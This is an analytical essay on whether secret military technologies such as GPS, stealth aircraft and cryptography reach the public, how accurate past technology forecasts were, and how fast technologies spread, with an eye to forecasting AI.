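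Civilian use of GPS was already planned before President Ronald Reagan announced it, although popular accounts often credit him with opening the system to the world. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and Reagan announced that civilians everywhere could use GPS once it was ready. RAND's 1995 assessment, *The Global Positioning System*, calls this the first American pronouncement on civil use. But Kalafus, Kraemer and colleagues had already studied for the US Transportation Department how well GPS would serve civilian ships, aircraft and vehicles. They expected it to be operating "in about 1983", so they must have been writing before Reagan spoke.

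Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if it had a perfect clock. Since its clock is a cheap one, it needs a fourth satellite to correct the clock's error.

GPS satellites transmit a precise code for the military, which the Pentagon can encrypt, and a coarser one for everybody else. A receiver measures the signal's delay by sliding its own copy of the code until it matches the incoming one. Each element of the civilian code is about 300 metres long in space, ten times as long as one in the military code, and planners predicted that civilians would get positions accurate to 100 metres at best. But in tests during the 1970s, cheap receivers were accurate to within 20 to 30 metres.

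RAND does not explain the discrepancy, but it probably arose because receivers could align the two codes to within a tiny fraction of an element. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a separate study with the same title, put the error from a receiver's own noise at 1.5 metres, about half a percent of an element's length. Most of the natural error came from the upper atmosphere, which slows the signal slightly.

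### Making the civilian signal worse, and getting round it

The civilian GPS signal was much more accurate than the Pentagon had intended, and any enemy with a shop-bought receiver could use it. The Pentagon responded with Selective Availability, which deliberately introduced small errors into the orbital data the satellites broadcast and into their clocks. Only military receivers could remove these errors. The National Research Council estimated that Selective Availability typically added 24 metres of error to each distance measurement, compared with 7 metres from the largest natural source. This reduced civilian accuracy to about 100 metres, the level planners had originally expected.

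In a clear case of spin-on, the Pentagon bought more than 10,000 civilian GPS receivers during the 1991 Gulf War because it had too few military ones. Some soldiers bought their own or had relatives send them. According to RAND, close to 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial models, so the government switched off Selective Availability to help its troops.

In peacetime, users removed the deliberate errors of Selective Availability with differential correction. An operator places a receiver at a point whose exact position is known from a survey. Any difference between that position and the one GPS gives is error. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so the operator calculates corrections for each satellite and broadcasts them. The corrections also remove natural errors.

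| Civilian method | Accuracy of position |
|---|---|
| Basic signal, as planners predicted | 100 metres at best |
| Basic signal, as tested in the 1970s | 20–30 metres |
| Basic signal with Selective Availability | About 100 metres |
| Basic signal without it, measured by 1995 | 5–10 metres |
| Differential correction | A few metres |
| Surveyors' version, using the radio wave itself | A few centimetres |

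The National Research Council pointed out that while the Air Force was degrading the civilian GPS signal, the Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning networks that would together correct it across the whole country. Russia's rival system, GLONASS, did not degrade its civilian signal.

Commercial users complained that Selective Availability forced them to spend billions of dollars a year on corrections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*. That amount is hard to believe, because an industry estimate in RAND's study put worldwide sales of all GPS equipment in 1995 at under $1.3 billion, though the estimate left out correction services.

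### Why the Pentagon gave it up

In 1995, RAND advised keeping Selective Availability, which degraded the civilian GPS signal, until the military had other ways to deny GPS to an enemy. It thought the policy did little to stop crude missiles such as the Scud, because GPS improved their accuracy by only 20–25% with or without the degradation, too little to matter. RAND was more worried about accurate cruise missiles, but an enemy could use differential correction to guide those despite the degraded signal. The best remaining argument for Selective Availability was that if the Pentagon turned it off in peacetime, civilians would come to depend on the better signal, making it politically difficult to turn back on in a crisis.

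The National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study for Congress, said the Pentagon should stop degrading the GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Lopez, reporting for Flightglobal, quotes their warning that the practice made foreign governments doubt America's commitment to GPS. Congress then pressed the Pentagon to act. The text in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* banned Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces.

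Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he said civilians would be able to fix their position up to ten times more accurately. He also said scientific advances now allowed better civilian access without harming national security, according to AFP's *Clinton Okays More Accurate GPS Service* (2000). By then the military had shown that it could jam GPS in one region without affecting the signal elsewhere. In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

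The Pentagon gave up a restriction on GPS that no longer achieved much, once it had a more precise replacement. It still encrypts its own signal and controls the satellites. The public gained the use of GPS and the right to make and sell receivers.

### Did civilians take up GPS sooner than expected?

The system was about ten years late. The study for the Transportation Department had projected that it would be operating around 1983, but the government declared it ready for civilians only in December 1993 and fully operational for the military in 1995. Budget cuts and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which was due to carry later satellites, caused delays.

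Surveyors could use GPS when only a handful of satellites were in orbit, because they could take measurements whenever enough of them passed overhead. Manufacturers were selling them equipment by the mid-1980s. The US GPS Industry Council told RAND that satellite surveying cost a fifth to a tenth as much as conventional methods. Surveyors' purchases paid for research that made receivers cheaper for everyone else. By 1995 a basic receiver cost about $300, and civilian receivers outnumbered military ones by more than ten to one. American forces expected to have 60,000 portable receivers by the turn of the century, while Japanese drivers were already installing about 35,000 a month in their cars, partly because most Japanese streets have no names.

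Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* said in 1996 that the commercial market had "exploded faster than anyone had predicted". That may be true of officials' predictions in the 1970s, but the magazine does not appear to cite any prediction that the market exceeded. But in 1995 manufacturers forecast that annual sales would rise from $510 million in 1993 to $8.5 billion in 2000, with car navigation the largest part. One industry observer told RAND that prices low enough for a mass market in American cars might be 18 to 24 months away, but American drivers did not buy navigation units in large numbers until the mid-2000s.

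### Why stealth stayed with a few states

A radar detects an aircraft by its echo, which weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal spreads out both on the way out and on the way back. In 1974 the Pentagon began a programme to cut by a factor of ten the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an American aircraft, which required making the echo 10,000 times weaker. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, compares this to shrinking an ordinary aircraft to the size of a gnat.

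The aircraft's shape mattered more than any coating, so engineers needed a theory of how edges and surfaces scatter radar waves. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, developed an important part of that theory and published it openly in Russian. The US Air Force translated his work, and engineers at Northrop, which later built the B-2 bomber, recognised it as a breakthrough. Soviet officials presumably let him publish because they saw no military use for the work.

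American secrecy was imperfect too. The Soviet Union had learned of the stealth research from American trade magazines by 1975, before the Pentagon put the programme in its most restricted category in 1976. The Pentagon admitted in 1980 that the programme existed, but hid Lockheed's F-117 attack aircraft until November 1988, five years after deploying it. Details were harder to get, and published estimates of how large the B-2 would look to radar ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre.

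Rivals knew the theory and knew about the programme, but they still could not easily build the aircraft. Westwick attributes much of this difficulty to manufacturing. Workers had to shape panels to unprecedented tolerances, and the radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Designers and production staff worked in the same buildings so they could solve problems face to face, and much of what they learned was tacit. Stealth also required computers, first to calculate the radar echoes and then to fly aircraft whose odd shapes made them unstable.

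Westwick quotes Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design group, as saying that the Soviets could not copy the group's earlier SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough. General Groves said much the same about the atomic bomb in 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested one. Such claims are suspect when they come from the people who built the original.

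The record on stealth aircraft, though, mostly supports the claim that manufacturing difficulty slows a technology's spread. The F-117 first flew in 1981. Russia's Su-57 did not fly until 2010, and China's J-20 followed in 2011, although Serbian forces had shot down an F-117 in 1999 and left wreckage for others to study. Manufacturing was probably not the only obstacle. Russia's military budget collapsed with the Soviet Union, and China's aircraft industry lagged in other respects. Most other countries that now fly stealth aircraft bought American F-35s.

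Stealth also had no commercial use, Westwick observes, so no civilian customers paid to make it better or cheaper, as surveyors had done for GPS. Only governments fly stealth aircraft, even though the public can read Ufimtsev's equations.

### The results of the four-part test

Public-key cryptography comes closest to passing, but its inventors expected it to spread faster than it did.

| | Secret? | Military? | Reached the public? | Sooner than forecast? |
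|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Yes at GCHQ, never at the universities | Partly: GCHQ served the armed forces, but the public version came from universities | Yes, through independent discovery | No |
| GPS | Only in part, mainly early studies and the encrypted signal | Yes | Yes, though the US government keeps control | Mixed: the system was late, and car navigation in America came later than the industry hoped, but the civilian signal was better than planned |
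| Stealth aircraft | Yes | Yes | No | No, since the public still has none |

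## Were the experts' forecasts as wrong as the famous quotations suggest?

Some of the famous forecasts were wrong, but they are weaker evidence than they look. They usually come from experts who thought an invention was impossible or decades away shortly before it appeared. When researchers have checked whole lists of old forecasts, most of the errors they found were predictions of technologies that did not arrive on time. Both kinds of evidence are about when technologies arrive, not how they spread.

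Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the case against the experts in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a response to people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for. He argues that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to leading scientists. One reason he gives is that an expert who says "fifty years" may mean only that he can't see how to build the technology, which feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Another is that the timing depends on what the best-informed people know, so anyone outside the leading project is judging from worse information. He adds that experts tend to judge a problem's difficulty by today's tools, although better tools may soon make it easy.

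Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers as evidence that their forecasts had little basis. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance of it happening within just over 120 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked the same question about every task and gave an even chance within about 45 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close.

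Toby Ord argues more cautiously in *The Precipice* that an eminent scientist's confident dismissal is a reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Neither Ord nor Yudkowsky claims that technologies usually arrive sooner than forecast. Yudkowsky points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

Both rely on Wilbur Wright's forecasts about flight and those of Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi about atomic energy. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 reply on the discussion site LessWrong, largely accepts their conclusions but questions whether these examples support them.

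### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In a speech accepting a gold medal in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. He was flying by 1903, and he said the shock had put him off making predictions. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces the speech.

Wilbur Wright made the remark in August 1901, as the brothers left Kitty Hawk after a discouraging season. Their new glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they suspected that the published figures they had used were wrong. His exact words are uncertain. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which Wilbur says he predicted that men would fly one day but not "within our lifetime". That roughly agrees with his other version, since both brothers were about thirty, but Orville remembered him saying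 "not within a thousand years".

The LessWrong reply points out that the evidence for this forecast is Wilbur's own story, told seven years later to an audience that had come to honour him. He may have invented it, misremembered it or been venting his frustration. Frustration seems most likely, because he soon acted as if he thought the problem could be solved. By the end of August, Octave Chanute had invited him to address an engineering society, and according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, preparing the speech made him re-examine everything the brothers had done. That autumn they tested model wings in a wind tunnel to get better figures. The remark was also private, so it is weak evidence of how far to trust experts' published forecasts.

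There were public dismissals of flight too. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* reports that in 1895 the physicist Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and that a 1903 New York Times editorial predicted they would take one to ten million years to develop. Such lists need checking, because when the reply's author looked up two quotations from a list that Yudkowsky had linked to, he or she could find support for only one.

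Pessimism was common. In a 1909 deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur said that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". But experts had been too hopeful not long before. The Wrights recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that for a time between 1885 and 1900 there was "high hope that the age of flying was at hand". Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a machine paid for by the French government failed, and two leading glider pilots died in crashes. The pessimism of 1901 was partly a reaction to forecasts that had predicted flight too soon.

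### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, addressed the British Association on 11 September 1933. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported his view that experiments had shown that the hope of getting energy by splitting atoms was "moonshine".

Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, which was firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. A proton has a positive charge, so nuclei repel it, and very few protons cause a reaction. Each reaction can release more energy than the proton carried, but the accelerator uses far more energy on the protons that don't cause one.

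Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times, and Rutherford's confidence irritated him. He thought of using neutrons instead. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and the reaction would keep itself going.

Ord writes in his main text that Szilard had this idea "the very next morning". Szilard himself gave two accounts, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*. In one, he had the idea as soon as he read the newspaper on 12 September. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October.

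Even then he did not know which element would work. He tried beryllium and failed, according to a Web of Stories interview with a physicist he later visited in Washington. Chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until December 1938, so for five years after Rutherford's speech nobody could have named a practical method. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Rutherford had given no date, but anyone who took him to mean "never" or "not for generations" was badly misled.

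Rutherford may have been deliberately hiding what he saw as a possible weapon, as Ord mentions in a footnote. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says Rutherford feared that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. If he was hiding his views, his statement is poor evidence about experts' foresight. Ord replies that the public still could not trust the statement, which is true, but that argument concerns experts' honesty rather than their foresight.

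The LessWrong reply also suggests that the forecast's failure is less surprising because the forecast provoked the discovery that refuted it. A commenter objected that this makes Ord's case stronger, since Rutherford could hardly have known that dismissing the idea would inspire someone to pursue it. The commenter is right, and the reply's author mostly conceded the point.

### Fermi's ten per cent

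In early 1939, soon after the news of fission, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to find out what Fermi thought about a chain reaction. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it is your chance of dying. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the story on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote.

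Fermi ran the first reactor himself nearly four years later, but that doesn't show his forecast was bad. If he had made fifty forecasts of ten per cent, about five should have come true. Without the other forty-nine, nobody can tell whether he was a bad forecaster or this was one of the five.

Fermi's figure of ten per cent was also defensible at the time, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released. A chain reaction needed each fission to release enough neutrons to cause at least one more, and Fermi later explained that a slightly higher or lower number could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible at all. Two teams at Columbia University, one of them Fermi's, set out to measure the number, and he changed his mind as the results came in.

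Commenters on the LessWrong reply made two good objections. One was that a badly communicated forecast can do as much damage as a wrong one. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than ten per cent, so if experts habitually say "remote" when they mean one in ten, listeners can't tell from their forecasts when to worry. The reply's author answered that Rabi had solved this by asking for a number. That works only if someone asks and the expert is willing to answer.

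The other objection was that Fermi's exact figure matters less than what he didn't know. In 1939 Fermi, the world's leading expert on neutrons, lacked the facts he needed to say whether a chain reaction was possible, and less than four years later he had one running. He could not have given anyone much warning, however well he chose his percentage. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's position in the exchange, and it holds even if Fermi made no mistake.

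### What four cases can prove

The LessWrong reply counts a fourth case, the atomic bomb's surprise to the general public, though secrecy explains much of that. Its more serious objection is that Yudkowsky and Ord wanted to show that experts miss things, so they probably looked for experts who had. Experts have made thousands of forecasts about technology, and someone could find four bad ones whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1%. The four cases are therefore almost no help in judging which figure is closer to the truth.

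Selected quotations could just as easily make experts look farsighted. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote before the First World War, and Szilard recalls having read it in an interview published by the American Institute of Physics. This one example does not show that novelists can forecast weapons thirty years ahead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological progress, gave the best answer to the complaint. Hand-picked examples can still be informative if they come from a small set. Suppose there have been only a hundred important technologies, and the aeroplane and the atomic bomb took nearly everyone by surprise. Then at least 2% of important technologies have done so, even if someone picked those two because they were surprising. That may be enough to justify preparing when a technology is dangerous, but it is far too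 low to support a forecast that AI will arrive, or spread, sooner than experts think.

He proposed a study by his group, AI Impacts, as a fairer sample. The study examined 37 technological trends and found ten events, including the invention of nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

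A jump in a trend need not surprise the people who follow the subject. Intercontinental missiles abruptly cut the time needed to send a weapon across the Atlantic, but AI Impacts thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted this, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and any rocket with enough range had to be very fast. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a better example of expert error. Physicists took their leading theory to mean that no superconductor could work at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until researchers found one in 1987 that worked at more than 90. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the ten events surprised the experts.

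### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

A better test is to score every forecast on a list made beforehand. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned professional futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each of Kahn and Wiener's predictions from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant a prediction that had not come true yet, and a 5 meant one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the ratings and counted a prediction as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

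About 45% of the predictions passed. The best included widespread business use of computers, cheap high-capacity communications and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The judges gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, but fewer than about half were right in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing was steadily getting more capable and cheaper, and falling costs let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going.

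Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, looked at these results when deciding how far ahead it could usefully plan. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, warns that the 45% figure is hard to interpret. Many predictions were vague, and the judges differed widely in how many they thought had come true. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so no one can tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

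He is more confident that they were far too sure of themselves. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That gives a probability between about 17% (odds of one to five) and 83% (odds of five to one). If the less likely innovations could have a chance as high as 83%, the hundred "very likely" ones should have had a better chance than that. At least 83 should have come true, nearly twice as many as did.

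### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in or around 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an Army study and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer.

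Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt competent to assess on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A technology counted as achieved if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, by 2020. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

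| Kind of forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about physical equipment, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Albright found the same pattern with different forecasters, judges and decades.

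The overall score probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Army employees judged the forecasts about military technology, some of which came from the Army itself. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which could have raised or lowered the score. And they combined forecasts that contradicted each other. One writer said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with them. The combined list shows how often forecasters were right, but a general in 2000 could not have used it to decide which of them to believe.

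### Too early or too late?

On the lists that researchers have scored, most of the visible errors came from expecting technologies too early. More than 55% of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list had not occurred by 2000, according to Albright's abstract. The economist John Kay reached a similar view of their book. He observes that nobody lives in undersea colonies or lights cities with artificial moons, and that someone projecting the pace of progress from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, except in electronics.

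These studies would miss most errors in the other direction, though. Nearly all the forecasts they scored said that something would happen by a certain date. A forecast was counted as too early if the event hadn't happened by then, but it was counted as correct even if the event happened ten years before the date and the forecaster had been too slow. The lists also left out technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this omission in their study and consider it more serious than the other limitations they discuss.

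The results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarise, counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time. If a forecast made in 2000 predicted that a technology would arrive in 2020, it would succeed only if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. An arrival in 2008 would count as a failure under this rule but a success under Kott and Perconti's. Under the stricter rule, only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded.

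A fair test of direction would also need forecasts that something would not happen. One study that Kott and Perconti describe included such forecasts. In 1981, its forecasters expected nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care to occur and the other nine not to. By 2011, they had been wrong about five. Kott and Perconti don't say in their summary how many of those five the forecasters had expected not to occur, which is the figure needed for this test.

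Computing may well be the field where forecasts of success were most often too cautious. Kay thinks electronics was the one area where a 1966 projection would have underestimated progress, and IBM's early estimates of demand for its 650 computer were far too low. AI runs on computers, so this record is more relevant to it than forecasts about undersea colonies. But AI has also had premature forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do.

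## How often does military technology reach the public, and what speeds or stops it?

None of the technologies examined so far clearly passes all four parts of the test. The last column of the table gives the number of years between a technology's first working version and its first use by the public or ordinary businesses.

| Technology | Secret? | Military? | Reached the public? | Sooner than forecast? | Years to public use |
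|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Partly, for commercial reasons | No | Yes, mainly as passengers | Mixed: it flew sooner than Wilbur Wright expected, but private aeroplanes never became common | 10, to a scheduled passenger service |
| Laser | One project of several | Partly, through funding | Yes | Mixed | 1, to the first sales and eye treatment |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | No | No, though the Soviet bomb came early | None in over 80 years |
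| Nuclear power | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes, as electricity | Mixed: it came sooner than pre-war sceptics expected, but utilities built far less than forecast | About 12, from the first reactor to a Soviet power station |
| Colossus | Yes | Yes | Not while it was useful | No | None |
| ENIAC and its descendants | Yes, until 1946 | Yes | Yes | Partly: businesses bought more than IBM forecast | 6 to an office computer, 30 to a home kit |
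| Internet | No | Partly, through funding | Yes | Mixed | About 20, from ARPANET to commercial connections |
| Public-key cryptography | Yes at GCHQ, no at the universities | Partly | Yes | No | About 18, from GCHQ's practical method to PGP |
| GPS | In part | Yes | Yes | Mixed | About 7, from the first satellites to surveyors' receivers |
| Stealth aircraft | Yes | Yes | No | No | None in over 40 years |

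ENIAC and its descendants come closest to qualifying, but IBM's low forecasts were about sales of particular models, not about when the public would have computers. Laser holography, which grew out of classified radar research, might also qualify, but nobody seems to have forecast when the public would see it.

The figures in the last column depend heavily on what counts as public use. The laser took one year to reach an eye patient but 14 years to reach a supermarket checkout.

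Five of the ten technologies were secret and military from the start: the bomb, nuclear power, Colossus, ENIAC and stealth aircraft. Of these, only nuclear power and ENIAC's descendants reached the public. These five are well-known technologies rather than a random sample of secret projects, so two in five is not a reliable estimate of how often secret military technology reaches the public.

### The technologies that nobody lists

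No outsider can fairly count how often secret military technology reaches the public, because that would require a list of every secret project, including the failures and the ones that are still secret. People who make historical comparisons therefore choose from the technologies they have heard of, which are more likely to be ones that spread. They rarely mention the gasdynamic laser, which the US Air Force developed in secret, tested in an aircraft and then dropped. This selection bias makes secret technologies look more likely to reach the public than they are.

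Patent records give a rare indication of how large the bias can be. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep thousands of inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 patent applications that received these orders. By 1979 the Patent Office had granted 6,353 of them, which made them public. The other quarter had been abandoned or were still secret, and two applications on cryptography did not become public until 2000.

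About 70% of the secret patent applications that Gross identified had become patents by 1950. Among only those that eventually became patents, the figure is 93%, so someone who studied only those patents would overestimate how many wartime inventions became public within five years of the war. Some of the difference is probably due to inventors giving up on ideas that had lost their value in peacetime, rather than to suppression. But both figures leave out known Manhattan Project patents, which generally stayed secret for longer.

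### How often does a government control an important invention?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. One exploratory study looked for a base rate in a list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, to help forecast whether the US government will control the first AGI. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled the list from three kinds of technology: general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a scientific field pursued and reached, and technologies with important civilian and military uses.

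The study counts the government as controlling an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Some innovations had several developers, so the study could credit the government with a fraction of a case.

| Innovations | Number of cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| In war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
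| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

"High cost" means that a project took a share of the economy equivalent to more than a billion dollars today. Both patterns are plausible, because governments spend heavily in wartime and few private developers can afford the largest projects, but the samples are tiny. If the government had controlled two of the eight expensive innovations instead of three, the share would have been 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper ones. As the study acknowledges, the wartime figure also essentially compares the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War with all other years, so anything else that distinguished that period could explain the difference.

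One reader objected to how the study coded government control. The study recorded none for the aeroplane, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were building aircraft for the government during the Second World War, and none for the decoding of the human genome, which the government started and largely paid for. The list also mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with very narrow achievements, such as redesigning a protein so that a virus can infect new hosts.

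The study's author replied that most of the coding came from Anderson-Samways, who treated the Wright brothers as the aeroplane's inventors. The reader answered that, by the same reasoning, nobody should expect a government to control AI, because researchers invented neural networks with little government involvement. The author agreed that it is unclear which stage of AI development will matter most.

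Not counting the aeroplane as a government project is defensible if the question is who invented it, but leaving out the genome is harder to defend. Counting the genome as a government project would raise the overall rate from 28% to about 32%, and counting the aeroplane as well would raise it to about 35%. These changes are as large as some of the differences the study reports.

A more basic limitation is that the study measures who controlled a technology around the time of its invention, not whether it later reached the public. The atomic bomb and the computer can both count as government innovations, although only the computer ended up in people's homes. So even if the 28% figure were perfectly accurate, it would not be a measure of how often military technology reaches the public.

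### What happened when wartime secrecy ended?

The wartime patent orders give better evidence of what secrecy does to an invention. Under a law of July 1940, patent examiners sent sensitive applications to a special office, where four agencies reviewed them. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. The inventor could not appeal and, from 1941, risked two years in prison for disobeying. About one application in 25 received an order. The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and methods of refining fuel.

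Then nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945. By the end of that year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy. This gave Gross a natural experiment, because an inventor who applied in 1940 could have spent five years under secrecy, while one who applied in 1945 spent only a few months. Gross could compare long and short periods of secrecy, measuring each secret patent against others from the same year and technical field.

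He measured how often others built on an invention by counting the later patents that cited it. The government chose better inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with others would have been misleading. The secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same age and type. Among firms with no government research contract, longer secrecy reduced later use. Relative to comparable patents that were not secret, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Firms with government contracts showed no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

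The loss of later inventions was mostly temporary. Inventions filed three or four years later cited patents that had been secret for a short time more often than those kept secret longer, but this difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the original ideas.

Secrecy also seems to have delayed sales. Technical terms that first appeared in the titles of secret wartime patents were almost absent from the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were as common there as terms from other wartime patents. This evidence covers only one company, and terms could be missing because Du Pont had stopped buying or licensing other firms' products rather than because it was withholding its own.

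The effect on firms lasted longer. Those that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in that field again, at least until 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Affected firms may have stopped inventing in those fields or chosen to keep their inventions to themselves.

The orders also kept the inventions out of print. New terms from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945. This shows that the public did not learn the details, but it does not show whether foreign spies did.

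Wartime secrecy usually delayed an invention by only a few years if the government later lifted the restrictions. The mass release of 1945 was unusual, and some inventions remained secret. Many of the wartime inventions came from private companies, so the government was restricting civilian work as well as developing its own.

### How long does it take to adopt a technology?

Economists have studied the speed of adoption in larger samples. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country or group. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had spread faster than older ones.

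Few countries recorded when somebody first used a technology, so the researchers estimated the date from how its use grew. Growth is usually steep at first and then levels off. If telephone use is still rising steeply in one country but levelling off in another, the first country probably started later. This method needs good data, and it sometimes dates a country's adoption of a technology to decades before its invention.

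Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, after discarding the 43% of their estimates that were implausible or too imprecise. The table gives some of their results.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
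| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

On average, the lag was about 1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. Solar power is an exception, probably because it was expensive for decades and had to compete with cheap electricity from other sources. New mobile networks had an easier start because countries already had phone companies and millions of customers.

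The lag also depends on the starting date. The internet's lag is six years if counted from 1983, when ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, but 20 years if counted from ARPANET's first message in 1969. Even after adopting a technology, a country may not use it widely. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as rich countries do.

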